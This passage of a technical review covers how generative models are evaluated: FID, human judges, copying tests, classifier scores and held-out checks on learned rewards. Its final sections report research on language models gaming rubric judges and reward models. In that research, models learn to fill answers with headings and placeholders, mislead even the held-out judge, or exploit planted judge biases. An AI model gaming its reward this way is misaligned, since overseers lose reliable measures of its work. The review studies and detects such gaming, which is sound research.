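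They had reason to distrust this result because Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had just shown that FID can fall when images merely match ImageNet's classes better. The new method might have gained its advantage that way, since its discriminator learned to predict labels for small image regions, and the network that produced those labels had been trained with the help of VGG, an ImageNet classifier.

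Muckley and colleagues therefore recomputed the distances with SwAV on two collections of photographs, and their method still beat its competitors at every file size. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' resampling had lowered the SwAV distance far less than it lowered FID, so an advantage that came only from class matching should have shrunk sharply under SwAV.

In compression, unlike image generation, every restored picture can also be compared with its original. At settings where the two methods' pictures differed equally from the originals, pixel by pixel, the new method had the better FID at every file size. Muckley and colleagues add that a better FID doesn't guarantee that people would prefer the result.

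### The objection that every network has blind spots

Replacing Inception-v3 with another network may only replace one set of blind spots with another. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* using DINOv2, which they considered the hardest case because its features capture much more of an image's content. They used a sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares sorted projections of the features as MIND does, and divided it by the score for real photographs.

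Training on DINOv2 alone for 1,000 steps lowered this ratio from 1.81 to 1.01, so by that measure the generated images were as good as real ones. Some images, such as one of a lizard, became hard to tell from photographs, but a typewriter still had an implausible arrangement of keys.

So the objection is correct about any single network that training optimises. The usual reply is to use many different networks, since one may detect a flaw that another misses. Feng and colleagues train on ten networks at once and give more weight to whichever network's distance is furthest from its target. They argue that if the set of networks is diverse enough, the combined distance reaches 0 only when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones.

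That claim is too strong for their loss, which sums separate distances. Suppose the real images are red circles and green squares in equal numbers, and a generator produces equal numbers of red squares and green circles. The mix of colours is right and so is the mix of shapes, so the distance is 0 both in a network that records only colour and in one that records only shape, although every generated image is wrong. A panel of networks rules out such cases only if at least one network records colour and shape together.

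Feng and colleagues average the sliced Wasserstein ratio over 14 networks, four of which were not used in training. Their generator scored 1.30, compared with 2.05 for the model they started from, pMF-H trained with FD-loss. They say that a gain on this score "rules out reward hacking" because they never trained on that distance. But they did train on ten of the 14 networks, and changing the distance does not recover information that the features have discarded. The four held-out networks alone would give a stricter test.

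A held-out network can be useful despite its blind spots, as long as it registers the particular flaws that training has introduced. Training that never used a network doesn't directly reward flaws which that network misses. MAE, for example, registered the damage to JiT-H that CLIP did not, although MAE surely misses other things. A bad result in a held-out network is therefore informative even if the network is imperfect, while a good result is less informative. Yang and colleagues believe that some flaws in generated images escape every network they tried, and Feng and colleagues went beyond feature distances for this reason. They compared matched images using PickScore, a learned predictor of human preference that their training had not used, and their generator's image scored higher than that of the previous best one-step generator in 71.2% of cases.

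## Human judges, copying tests and downstream tasks

Human judgement is an obvious held-out measure because people can see errors that feature networks may miss, such as a typewriter with its keys in the wrong places, and because they answer far too slowly for a gradient search to exploit them directly. But people are poor at noticing whether a generator's images vary enough or were copied from its training data. Training a classifier on the generated images tests their variety, and searching the training data can find copies.

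### Telling real images from generated ones

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared 17 metrics with human judgements of 41 generators. The generators had learned from CIFAR-10, ImageNet, the Flickr portraits of FFHQ, or LSUN-Bedroom, a collection of bedroom photographs. The researchers paid 1,036 people, each of whom judged a single generator:

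1. The participant practised on 40 images, labelling each one real or fake and then seeing the correct answer.
2. The participant labelled 200 more images in the same way, with no time limit. Half were training photographs and half were generated.
3. The researchers recorded the share of the 200 that the participant got wrong.

An error rate of 50% means people cannot tell the generated images from photographs. At least 25 people judged each generator, giving over 207,000 answers in all.

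If FID tracked realism, generators with a lower FID would have higher error rates. The published figures give the following rank correlations, where 1 means that a lower FID always went with a higher error rate.

| Images | Generators | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 0.95 |
| Flickr faces | 9 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 11 | −0.15 |
| Bedrooms | 8 | −0.17 |

These correlations are imprecise because each collection has so few generators. Stein and colleagues used a different correlation coefficient and also found no strong relationship outside CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 generators also differ much more in quality, with FIDs from 1.8 to 48, so they are easier to rank.

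On ImageNet, diffusion models account for much of the disagreement:

| Generator | Type | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2, strong guidance | Diffusion | 17.24 | 33.0% |
| LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |
| DiT-XL/2, usual guidance | Diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% |
| ADM, no guidance | Diffusion | 11.84 | 26.6% |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 21.2% |
| BigGAN | GAN | 7.94 | 15.8% |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |

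StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 have almost the same FID, but people made nearly twice as many mistakes with DiT-XL/2. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms, people's error rates were significantly higher for diffusion models than for any other type of model. On faces, the study included only one diffusion model, which did about as well as the GANs.

The Projected GANs, whose discriminators use a pretrained image classifier, did badly with human judges. On faces, a Projected GAN and another GAN, InsGen, both had an FID of 3.46, but the judges' error rate was 12.0% for the Projected GAN and 25.5% for InsGen. On bedrooms, a Projected GAN variant had the lowest FID but an error rate of 14.8%, while a diffusion model with a slightly higher FID had an error rate of 38.7%. These results support the suspicion of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues that such discriminators improve FID more than they improve the images.

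Stein and colleagues blame the Inception network rather than the Fréchet formula. When they recomputed the distance with DINOv2, MAE or a large version of CLIP, it agreed much better with the human error rates. SwAV, one of the networks that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had suggested, agreed relatively poorly. Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2, but none of the generators they tested had been trained on a DINOv2 distance, and the agreement may not hold for generators that have been.

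### The variety that judges miss

FID can disagree with human judges without being wrong, because it also measures variety. Perhaps diffusion models make realistic images but with too little variety.

Stein and colleagues checked this with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different images in a set. It starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between all $n$ images, where each image has a similarity of 1 with itself. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

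$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{i}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

A set of $n$ identical images scores 1, and a set of $n$ images with no similarity to one another scores $n$.

They computed the score within each ImageNet class, using 100 images per class and DINOv2 features. Real photographs averaged 15.9, and DiT-XL/2 with its usual guidance averaged 14.2. The strongly guided version, which misled people most often, averaged 5.6, so its images had about a third of the variety of real photographs.

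The result depends on measuring variety within classes. When variety was measured over the whole set, in Inception features, the strongly guided images scored 129.9 and the photographs 88.6. Strong guidance seems to make the classes more distinct from one another, which raises the variety score for the whole set.

Lost variety does not explain GANs' advantage on FID, however. GigaGAN's images varied less within classes than those of most of the diffusion models, yet its FID was better than most of theirs. This comparison relies on DINOv2, the network the researchers recommend, so it is not fully independent.

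Participants might also have mistaken unusual photographs for fakes, which would penalise a generator that produces unusual images. On ImageNet and faces, Stein and colleagues found no link between how rare a photograph was and how often people called it fake. They found a weak link on the other two collections and attributed it to flawed training images, such as computer-rendered bedrooms.

The test made repetition especially hard to notice on ImageNet. Each participant saw 100 generated images from a collection with 1,000 classes, so few classes can have come up more than once. A generator that always produced the same flawless picture for each class could have reached an error rate of 50%.

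### The 2026 preference study

Yang and colleagues consulted people because their one-step generators, after training on Fréchet distances, beat strong multi-step systems on FDr6. They wanted to know whether the images really looked better or whether the team had only found "a broader but still hackable automatic metric".

They showed voters two 3 by 3 grids of images from the same ImageNet class and asked which had the higher visual fidelity. Voters could also declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each side. The sides were random and the sources hidden. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes, in two kinds of comparison:

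- **Trained against untrained:** voters compared each of three generators with its own earlier version. Both versions started from the same random noise, so the two grids corresponded image by image.
- **Generated against real:** voters compared images from three generators with validation photographs.

Voters preferred the trained version in all three generator families. But they still preferred the photographs, which have an FID of 1.68, to images from the strongest generator in the study, a trained pMF-H with an FID of 0.77.

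This is good evidence that training on the SIM networks (SigLIP, Inception and MAE) made the generated images look better to people. Every trained generator in the study used all three networks, so the study does not show how much of an FID gain from training on Inception alone would be visible to people.

The 2,929 votes also came from only 17 people, an average of 172 each, and the paper does not say how they were recruited. If a few people with similar tastes cast most of the votes, the result is less certain than the total suggests.

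Voters are more likely to notice repetition in a grid of nine images from one class than in a single image. But the question was about fidelity, so a voter who noticed nine similar dogs had no clear reason to mark them down.

### What a human test costs and how to game it

A generator that does well with human judges has reproduced visible properties of real images, because patterns that only a network responds to would not persuade people. But the generator may not have learned the full range of those properties, and its images may be copied from the training data.

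Participants in Stein and colleagues' study each took about 15 minutes and earned a little under £2, so judging one generator cost about £50 in pay. This is cheap enough for a final comparison, but human judging is too slow for checking hundreds of versions during training. The standard error was typically about 1.5 percentage points per generator, so two generators have to differ by more than about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

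The easiest way to game a human test is to increase guidance. Strong guidance raised the judges' error rate for DiT from 28.6% to 33.0%, but made the images much less varied. A laboratory could also show only its best images, or choose judges with little practice. The error rate also depends on what the judges expect. They called 14.5% of the real photographs fake when these were mixed with StyleGAN-XL's images, but 32.9% when they were mixed with the strongly guided DiT images, although both sets of photographs came from the same pool of 2,000.

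### Why copying gets an excellent FID

A generator that copies its training photographs would pass any test of realism. Its FID would also be excellent, because the usual reference set is the training set itself. If it returns every training image exactly once, its FID is 0. If it returns 50,000 training images at random, only sampling error raises its FID above 0. Validation photographs have an FID of 1.68, which reflects sampling error plus any systematic difference between the validation and training sets, so the copier should get a lower FID than they do.

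Adding feature networks does not help detect copying, because FDr also uses the training set as its reference. A generator that copies training images should score below 1 in all six networks, which would give it a better FDr6 than any generator that Yang and colleagues tested. The networks may miss different flaws in images, but they all fail to detect copying because they share a reference set.

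Comparing generated images with photographs kept out of training removes the advantage over real photographs that a generator gains by copying its training images, but does not reveal the copying. The generator would still score about as well as a new set of real photographs, which is the best score a generator could get without copying.

### Searching for copies

The simplest test looks for the nearest training image to each generated one. A fixed limit on the distance does not work well, because a plain picture, such as one of an empty sky, lies close to many others without being a copy. The calibrated distance corrects for this. If $t$ is the training image nearest to a generated image $x$, and $t_1,\dots,t_k$ are the training images nearest to $t$, it is

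$$\ell(x)=\frac{\lVert x-t\rVert}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert t-t_j\rVert},$$

where the distances compare pixels. Suppose two generated images are both at a distance of 2 from their nearest training image. If the neighbours of one training image are 10 away on average, the ratio is 0.2 and the generated image is probably a copy. If the neighbours of the other are 2.5 away, the ratio is 0.8 and the match means little.

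With this test, Stein and colleagues found that most of the CIFAR-10 generators produced copies. They found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms, so copying does not explain why the best generators there scored well in DINOv2 features. Some generated ImageNet and bedroom images reproduced the content of a training photograph with different pixels. For DiT-XL/2, fewer than 0.5% of images were close copies of this kind.

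No single choice of $k$ and the cut-off for the calibrated distance suited every generator and collection, so the researchers tuned both by hand. They advise using the test to find copies but not to rank generators. The calibrated distance also has the same sensitivity to small shifts that Theis and colleagues demonstrated for pixel distances.

Automatic tests avoid the tuning but have proved less reliable. One of them, the $C_T$ score, sorts training, test and generated images into groups of similar pictures and checks how often training images lie closer to generated images than to test images. If this happens much more often than expected by chance, the generator seems to be copying its training data.

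Another test, AuthPct, counts a generated image as a copy if it is closer to its nearest training image than that training image is to any other training image.

Both tests, $C_T$ and AuthPct, worked in a controlled experiment in which Stein and colleagues made sets of increasingly faithful reconstructions of training images. They then applied the tests to real CIFAR-10 generators and repeated the calculation with test photographs in place of the training photographs. No generator had seen the test photographs, so any sign of copying should have disappeared, but both scores stayed nearly the same. The researchers suspect that $C_T$ mostly responds to lost variety and AuthPct to realism. Reversing the roles of the training and generated images improved $C_T$, but the score still did not closely track the number of copies.

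This control is worth running for any copying test, and it takes little effort. If a test detects as much copying from photographs the generator never saw as from its training photographs, it is measuring something other than copying.

A generator that passes a reliable copying test has not simply stored its images. Random noise would pass too, so the test is useful only alongside evidence of realism and variety. Shifted or recoloured copies could also escape detection, as could images that combine parts of several photographs. Stein and colleagues did not design their search to detect such collages.

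### Training a classifier on generated images

If generated images contain what distinguishes one class of real photographs from another, a classifier should be able to learn the classes from them. Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, turned this into two scores for generators that take a class as input:

- **GAN-train** is the accuracy on real photographs of a classifier trained only on generated images. It falls if the images are unrealistic, lack variety or show the wrong class.
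- **GAN-test** is the accuracy on generated images of a classifier trained on real photographs. It falls if the images are not recognisable as the intended class, but it does not measure variety.

A generator that reproduces a single training image perfectly scores very well on GAN-test, so the measure has much the same weakness as the Inception score. Shmelkov and colleagues treat a GAN-test score far above the classifier's accuracy on new photographs as a sign of memorisation. Images that exaggerate the features of their class could produce the same result, because they are easier to recognise than real ones.

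The clearest case for using both scores comes from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs:

| Images | Inception score | FID | GAN-train | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 14.9 | 2.4 | 69.4% | – |
| SNGAN | 9.3 | 15.6 | 45.0% | 59.4% |
| WGAN-GP, larger version | 9.1 | 15.6 | 26.7% | 40.4% |
| WGAN-GP, smaller version | 8.2 | 20.6 | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| PixelCNN++ | 6.3 | 141.9 | 4.8% | 27.5% |

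SNGAN and the larger WGAN-GP have the same FID and almost the same Inception score, but a classifier learned far more from SNGAN's images. For PixelCNN++, the gap between GAN-train and GAN-test suggests that some images are recognisable but vary too little.

Five people compared pairs of images from SNGAN and WGAN-GP and showed no statistically significant preference for either generator. They chose SNGAN's image in 230 of 500 trials against the larger WGAN-GP and in 274 of 500 against the smaller one. This result partly reflects the limits of a small study with images only 32 pixels wide, which the participants found hard to compare.

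Shmelkov and colleagues also damaged real CIFAR-10 photographs to see which flaws affect each score. FID was 27.1 when they added mild noise to the full training set and 29.6 when they added it to a random 5,000 photographs. GAN-test was 95% in both cases, but GAN-train fell from 91% to 80%, reflecting the smaller set's lower variety. Replacing up to a fifth of the pixels with black or white dots reduced GAN-test from 82% to 15% but barely changed GAN-train, so a classifier can evidently learn from images that no person would accept as real.

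*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* points out that both scores also depend on the classifier. When Shmelkov and colleagues replaced their neural network with random forests, a much simpler method, SNGAN's GAN-train score on CIFAR-100 fell from 45.0% to 15.2%, but the ranking of the four GANs they compared did not change.

### The Classification Accuracy Score

In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) applied the idea behind GAN-train to the leading ImageNet generators of the time. They replaced every training photograph with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 classifier on these images and tested it on the real validation photographs. The classifier's accuracy is the Classification Accuracy Score, or CAS.

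They compared BigGAN-deep with two generators of other types, the variational autoencoder VQ-VAE-2 and HAM, which builds an image piece by piece. In the table, top-1 accuracy is how often the classifier's first choice is right, and top-5 accuracy is how often the right class is among its first five choices.

| Classifier's training images | Pixels | Top-1 | Top-5 | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
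| Real photographs | 128 | 68.8% | 88.8% | 165 | 1.6 |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 | 40.6% | 64.4% | 71 | 4.2 |
| HAM | 128 | 54.1% | 77.3% | 17 | 46.1 |
| Real photographs | 256 | 73.1% | 91.5% | 332 | 2.5 |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 | 42.7% | 65.9% | 109 | 11.8 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 | 54.8% | 77.6% | 43 | 38.1 |

At 256 pixels, a classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images instead of real ones lost 41.6% of its top-1 accuracy and 27.9% of its top-5 accuracy. (The paper's abstract swaps these two percentages.) HAM and VQ-VAE-2 have much worse Inception scores and FIDs than BigGAN-deep, but classifiers trained on their images were more accurate.

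Ravuri and Vinyals found that neither the Inception score, nor FID, nor any combination of the two predicted CAS. This is a serious failure because both scores use a network trained on ImageNet classification, so if they could predict usefulness for any task, it should be that one.

They also varied BigGAN-deep's truncation. At the narrowest setting, the Inception score was 339, slightly above that of real photographs, but top-1 accuracy was only 5.1%. FID was lowest at a setting of 1.0, while accuracy peaked at 1.5. Across the settings, top-1 accuracy had a correlation of −0.86 with the Inception score and 0.16 with FID. Tuning truncation on the Inception score would therefore have produced nearly the worst training images.

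Another experiment used VQ-VAE-2 to compress and reconstruct real photographs. The reconstructions looked nearly identical to the originals, and a classifier trained on them reached 69.9% accuracy. BigGAN-deep's images at a truncation of 1.0 gave an accuracy of only 39.1%, yet their FID was better, at 7.4 against 8.7 for the reconstructions. FID apparently penalises some change made by VQ-VAE-2 that has little effect on how the images look to people or how well they train a classifier.

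CAS can also show which classes a generator fails on. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised no real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas. FID cannot give reliable results for single classes because its bias is too large with the few images available for each class.

### What a high CAS shows

CAS is harder than FID to improve with patterns that trigger a network. For FID, a pattern only has to work on one fixed network, Inception-v3. For CAS, a new classifier trained on the generated images has to learn something that also holds for real photographs. A high CAS is therefore good evidence that a generator has learned features that separate the classes, and that these features vary roughly as they do in reality. CAS measures little about features that don't help with classification, such as the number of legs on a dog.

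Ravuri and Vinyals describe several ways to get a high CAS without a good generator. A generator that memorises its training set gets the same score as the real photographs, so CAS needs a copying test beside it. People would immediately reject a generator that mixes realistic images with pure noise, but it can also get a high CAS, because the classifier learns the classes from the realistic images and is tested only on real photographs, which never resemble the noise.

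In 2019, computing CAS took ten hours and cost about \$15, or 45 minutes and \$85. It was much more work than calculating FID from 50,000 images, but a small fraction of the cost of training a large generator.

CAS tests generated images as a replacement for real photographs, but people would more often add them to real ones. When Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the full ImageNet training set, the most useful were BigGAN-deep's least varied ones, which had the lowest CAS. These raised top-5 accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, while most other additions lowered it. Clear but repetitive images may do little harm when added to a varied set of photographs. A high CAS therefore does not guarantee that generated images will improve an existing dataset.

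### Retinal images as extra training data

Doctors often have few examples of the condition they want a classifier to detect, which gives them a reason to generate more. In *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether FID identifies the generators whose images help train such a classifier.

Their main dataset contains photographs of the back of the eye. The training set had 2,616 photographs of eyes with signs of glaucoma that warrant referral and 78,537 of eyes without such signs. The researchers generated 75,921 more images of eyes with glaucoma, trained two classifiers on the combined set and tested them on real photographs. They did this with each of ten versions of StyleGAN3, saved at different points in training, whose FIDs ranged from 176 down to 17.

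Versions with better FIDs mostly produced less useful images. The researchers measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In their convention, −1 means that the version with the better FID always produces the more useful images, and 1 means that it always produces the less useful ones. The result was 0.69, so the version with the better FID produced the less useful images in 38 of the 45 pairs.

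Wu and colleagues tried six other metrics, including distances in the features of CLIP and of RETFound, a network trained on retinal images. None did better, and all gave values between 0.64 and 0.69. The metrics mostly agreed with one another, so a team that checked FID against a second feature network would have felt reassured.

The results for diffusion models are less informative. The researchers compared seven versions of one model on the same task, and seven versions of another on marking the layers of the retina in scans. FID had no significant relationship with usefulness in either case ($\tau$ of −0.24 and −0.14). But with only seven versions, $\tau$ has to reach about 0.71 in either direction to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The second task also had only 50 test scans, too few for a stable FID.

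The reversal for StyleGAN3 is statistically clear, but all ten versions came from one training run, and another run might behave differently. Wu and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, but they suggest that the images may have become less varied, contained too few difficult cases or matched their labels imperfectly.

The design of the experiment could also have contributed. Every added image had the glaucoma label, so a classifier could reduce its training error by recognising generated images instead of glaucoma. Crude images would be easy to tell from photographs and might leave the way the classifier labels real eyes mostly unchanged, while convincing ones could distort it. Also adding generated images of healthy eyes would test this explanation.

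Wu and colleagues conclude that generated medical training data should be judged mainly by performance on the downstream task. Task performance is very close to a direct measure of the data's usefulness for training, but it is only another proxy for realism. The test data must still be held out, so a team that selects a generator using one set of test patients needs new patients for the final check.

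## Held-out scorers for learned rewards in molecules, text, images and code

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a separate network that learns to rate outputs, usually from pairs in which people marked the output they preferred. Training can exploit a reward model's errors in the same way it can exploit errors in FID.

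Researchers have used held-out scorers to check optimised molecules, text, images and code. Their experiments show that a second scorer can share the first one's errors, and that two scorers can disagree even before optimisation begins.

### Two control scores for molecules

Drug designers use programs that propose new molecules, guided by a classifier that predicts whether each molecule will act on a chosen protein. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, tested whether such programs exploit the classifier. For each of three proteins, they split a set of known molecules into two halves with the same share of active ones, then trained three classifiers:

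- The optimisation model learned from the first half, and its score guided the search for new molecules.
- The model control learned from the same half, but with a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the second half.

All three models were random forests, and each model's score was the share of its decision trees that voted "active". In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) repeated the experiment, running three search programs ten times each per protein. The optimisation score climbed, while the two control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell.

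The two controls separate quirks of the model from quirks of the data. Some molecules score well only because of random choices in growing one particular forest, and these should lose their high score in the model control. Others score well because of a pattern that exists only in the first half of the data, and these should keep their high score in the model control but lose it in the data control. If the optimised score ended at 0.9, the model control at 0.7 and the data control at 0.4, quirks of the model would account for 0.2 of the inflation and quirks of the data for another 0.3.

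*An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the original study, concludes from the data control's larger gap that quirks of the data contributed more. A larger gap is not enough to show this, because the data control differs from the optimisation model in both its data and its random choices, and its gap includes both effects. The data contributed more only if that gap was more than twice the model control's.

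All three classifiers also share a blind spot because they represent each molecule with the same list of 1,024 zeros and ones, recording the small fragments it contains. According to the same summary, high-scoring molecules often contained reactive groups or long chains that chemists could not feasibly make. A classifier that predicts only activity is not trained to penalise them, whichever half of the data it learned from.

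### A gap that existed before the search

Langevin and colleagues objected that the classifiers might already disagree about ordinary molecules, in which case a gap during the search would not show that the search had exploited anything. To test this, they set aside a tenth of the molecules, trained the three classifiers on the rest, and scored the set-aside molecules along with close chemical variants, which smoothed the estimates.

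The gap already existed in the set-aside molecules. Among those with the highest optimisation scores, the data control score differed from the optimisation score by about 0.3 on average for all three proteins. For one protein, EGFR, the best molecules had optimisation scores between 0.5 and 0.6 but data control scores below 0.2.

This is the optimiser's curse in a fixed set of molecules, since picking those that one classifier rates highest also selects for that classifier's errors. The errors were probably large because each dataset had only 667 to 842 molecules, of which only 40 to 140 were active.

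Langevin and colleagues used the set-aside molecules to work out how large a gap to expect:

1. They sorted the molecules into 25 groups by optimisation score and recorded the control scores in each group.
2. At every step of the search, they took the optimisation scores that the new molecules had reached and drew control scores at random from the matching groups.
3. The draws gave a range that should contain 95% of control scores if the search exploited nothing.
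4. They compared the actual control scores with this range. Only scores below it would be evidence of exploitation.

The control scores never fell below the range, so ordinary disagreement between the classifiers could explain the whole gap. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out exploitation, but in their discussion they go further and attribute the gap to the initial disagreement rather than to exploitation. The method is least reliable at the high scores a successful search reaches, because few set-aside molecules score that high.

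A second experiment used two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start. One task put similar molecules into both halves of the data. The other used larger forests whose trees had to base each final decision on at least three molecules instead of one. The search then produced no major gap. But the search also started from different molecules than in the original study, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the classifiers' agreement. Some of the resulting molecules were still useless as drugs, even though all three scores were high.

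An inflated score misleads a chemist in either case, but the remedy differs. If the classifiers disagreed from the start, the chemist needs better data or a better classifier. If the search is exploiting the classifier, the search should stop earlier. Renz and colleagues suggested stopping when the control scores stop rising. Langevin and colleagues point out that this requires holding back much of the data, which weakens the optimisation model and may be impossible when data are scarce.

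### Proxy and gold reward models

Measuring overoptimisation in text is expensive because it takes many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion weights, called the gold model. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion weights. The researchers then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

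They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers to each prompt and the proxy picks one. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. The gold score, set to 0 for the original model, followed these curves:

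$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to 0 at twice that distance. The second peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the first formula gives the following.

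| Answers per prompt | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to $d$, so it doesn't show where the gold score peaks. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000.

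Ordinary noise alone can't explain the fall in the gold score, because in the example of 1,000 candidate generators, normally distributed errors made selection less effective but never harmful. The researchers attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data led to better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. The distance $d$ cannot be used to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further for the same gain.

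The gold model stands in for the people who label answers. Within the experiment it is the target by definition, so it has no errors. This makes the curves unusually clean but leaves out cases where the labellers choose an answer that only looks right. In real training, a second reward model has its own errors, and the researchers warn that reward models may be substantially correlated.

### A second judge every 20 steps

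Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single correct answer to check against. One way to train a model on them is to write a list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric, and have a language model judge whether an answer meets each one. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $s_k$ is 1 when the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

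Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used two judges to measure how far such training inflates the reward. (They are a different team from the one that developed FD-loss.) They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on medical and science questions. The training judge was GPT-4o mini, and the held-out or "gold" judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company that costs 20 times as much per word. Every 20 training steps, they did the following:

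1. The current model answered prompts from a separate benchmark, with 1,000 medical prompts or 368 science prompts.
2. Both judges marked every answer against the same full rubric.
3. The researchers recorded the gold score and its gap from the training judge's score.
4. They also recorded overclaiming, the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected.

With the largest model on medical questions, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

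A gap between the two judges' scores could just mean that one judge is stricter, so Yang and colleagues ignore its size and check whether the scores diverge over time. If the gold judge always gave 30 points less, its curve would be lower but would still rise and fall with the other judge's.

They concede that this argument fails if the gold judge's errors change as the answers change, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content.

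As a remedy, they left out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no criterion brought a reward every time. All answers to the same prompt were still scored on the same criteria. The table gives percentages for the largest model, with late figures averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Questions | Rubric in training | Highest gold score | Late gold score | Late gap | Late reward in training |
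|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Complete | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 98.0 |
| Medical | About half left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 97.6 |
| Science | Complete | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 94.8 |
| Science | About half left out | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

Within each subject, the training rewards differ by at most a point, so they would not have shown that one science model's gold score was 7 points higher than the other's.

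*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three strong judges from different model families and counts a criterion as met only if all three accept it. Because the panel uses the same prompts and rubrics as the training judge, comparing them helps isolate the training judge's errors but cannot reveal errors in the rubric.

Requiring unanimity also makes the panel strict. If each of the three judges wrongly rejected 5% of the criteria that an answer met, and their errors were independent, the panel would reject 14.3% of them. That would create a gap even with no optimisation, so here too the change in the gap is more informative than its size.

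*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic judges, shows that rubric errors can remain even with a better judge. In one set of medical experiments, a weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of criteria, judged against a panel of leading models. But among criteria that answers began to receive credit for during training, the share wrongly accepted grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge, but judges working without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

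A model can also fool the held-out judge. The review describes experiments in which the training judge reasoned before giving its verdict. The resulting model's answers misled the gold judge too, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. When this happens, both scores rise together, so the gap between them does not reveal the problem.

Researchers can find out what a check would catch by introducing an error on purpose. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that gives the judge known biases, so researchers know what a model might exploit during training. *Checking the Checkers* covers experiments of this kind in which models began to exploit six of eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Finding no exploitation early in training is therefore weak evidence that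 a judge has no flaws.

### Reward models with the same pretraining

Most reward models start as a language model pretrained on a large collection of text, which researchers then fine-tune on human preferences. Two reward models fine-tuned on different preference data can still share errors from pretraining.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) measured the effect by pretraining five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For the largest model size on a summarising task, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

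The researchers then used one reward model to select the best of up to 64 answers and scored its selections with the others. Reward models from a different pretraining run gave these answers much lower scores than the model that selected them. Models from the same pretraining run scored them higher than models from other runs did, so they were poorer checks. The difference persisted in larger models, and reinforcement learning made the reward models' scores differ more.

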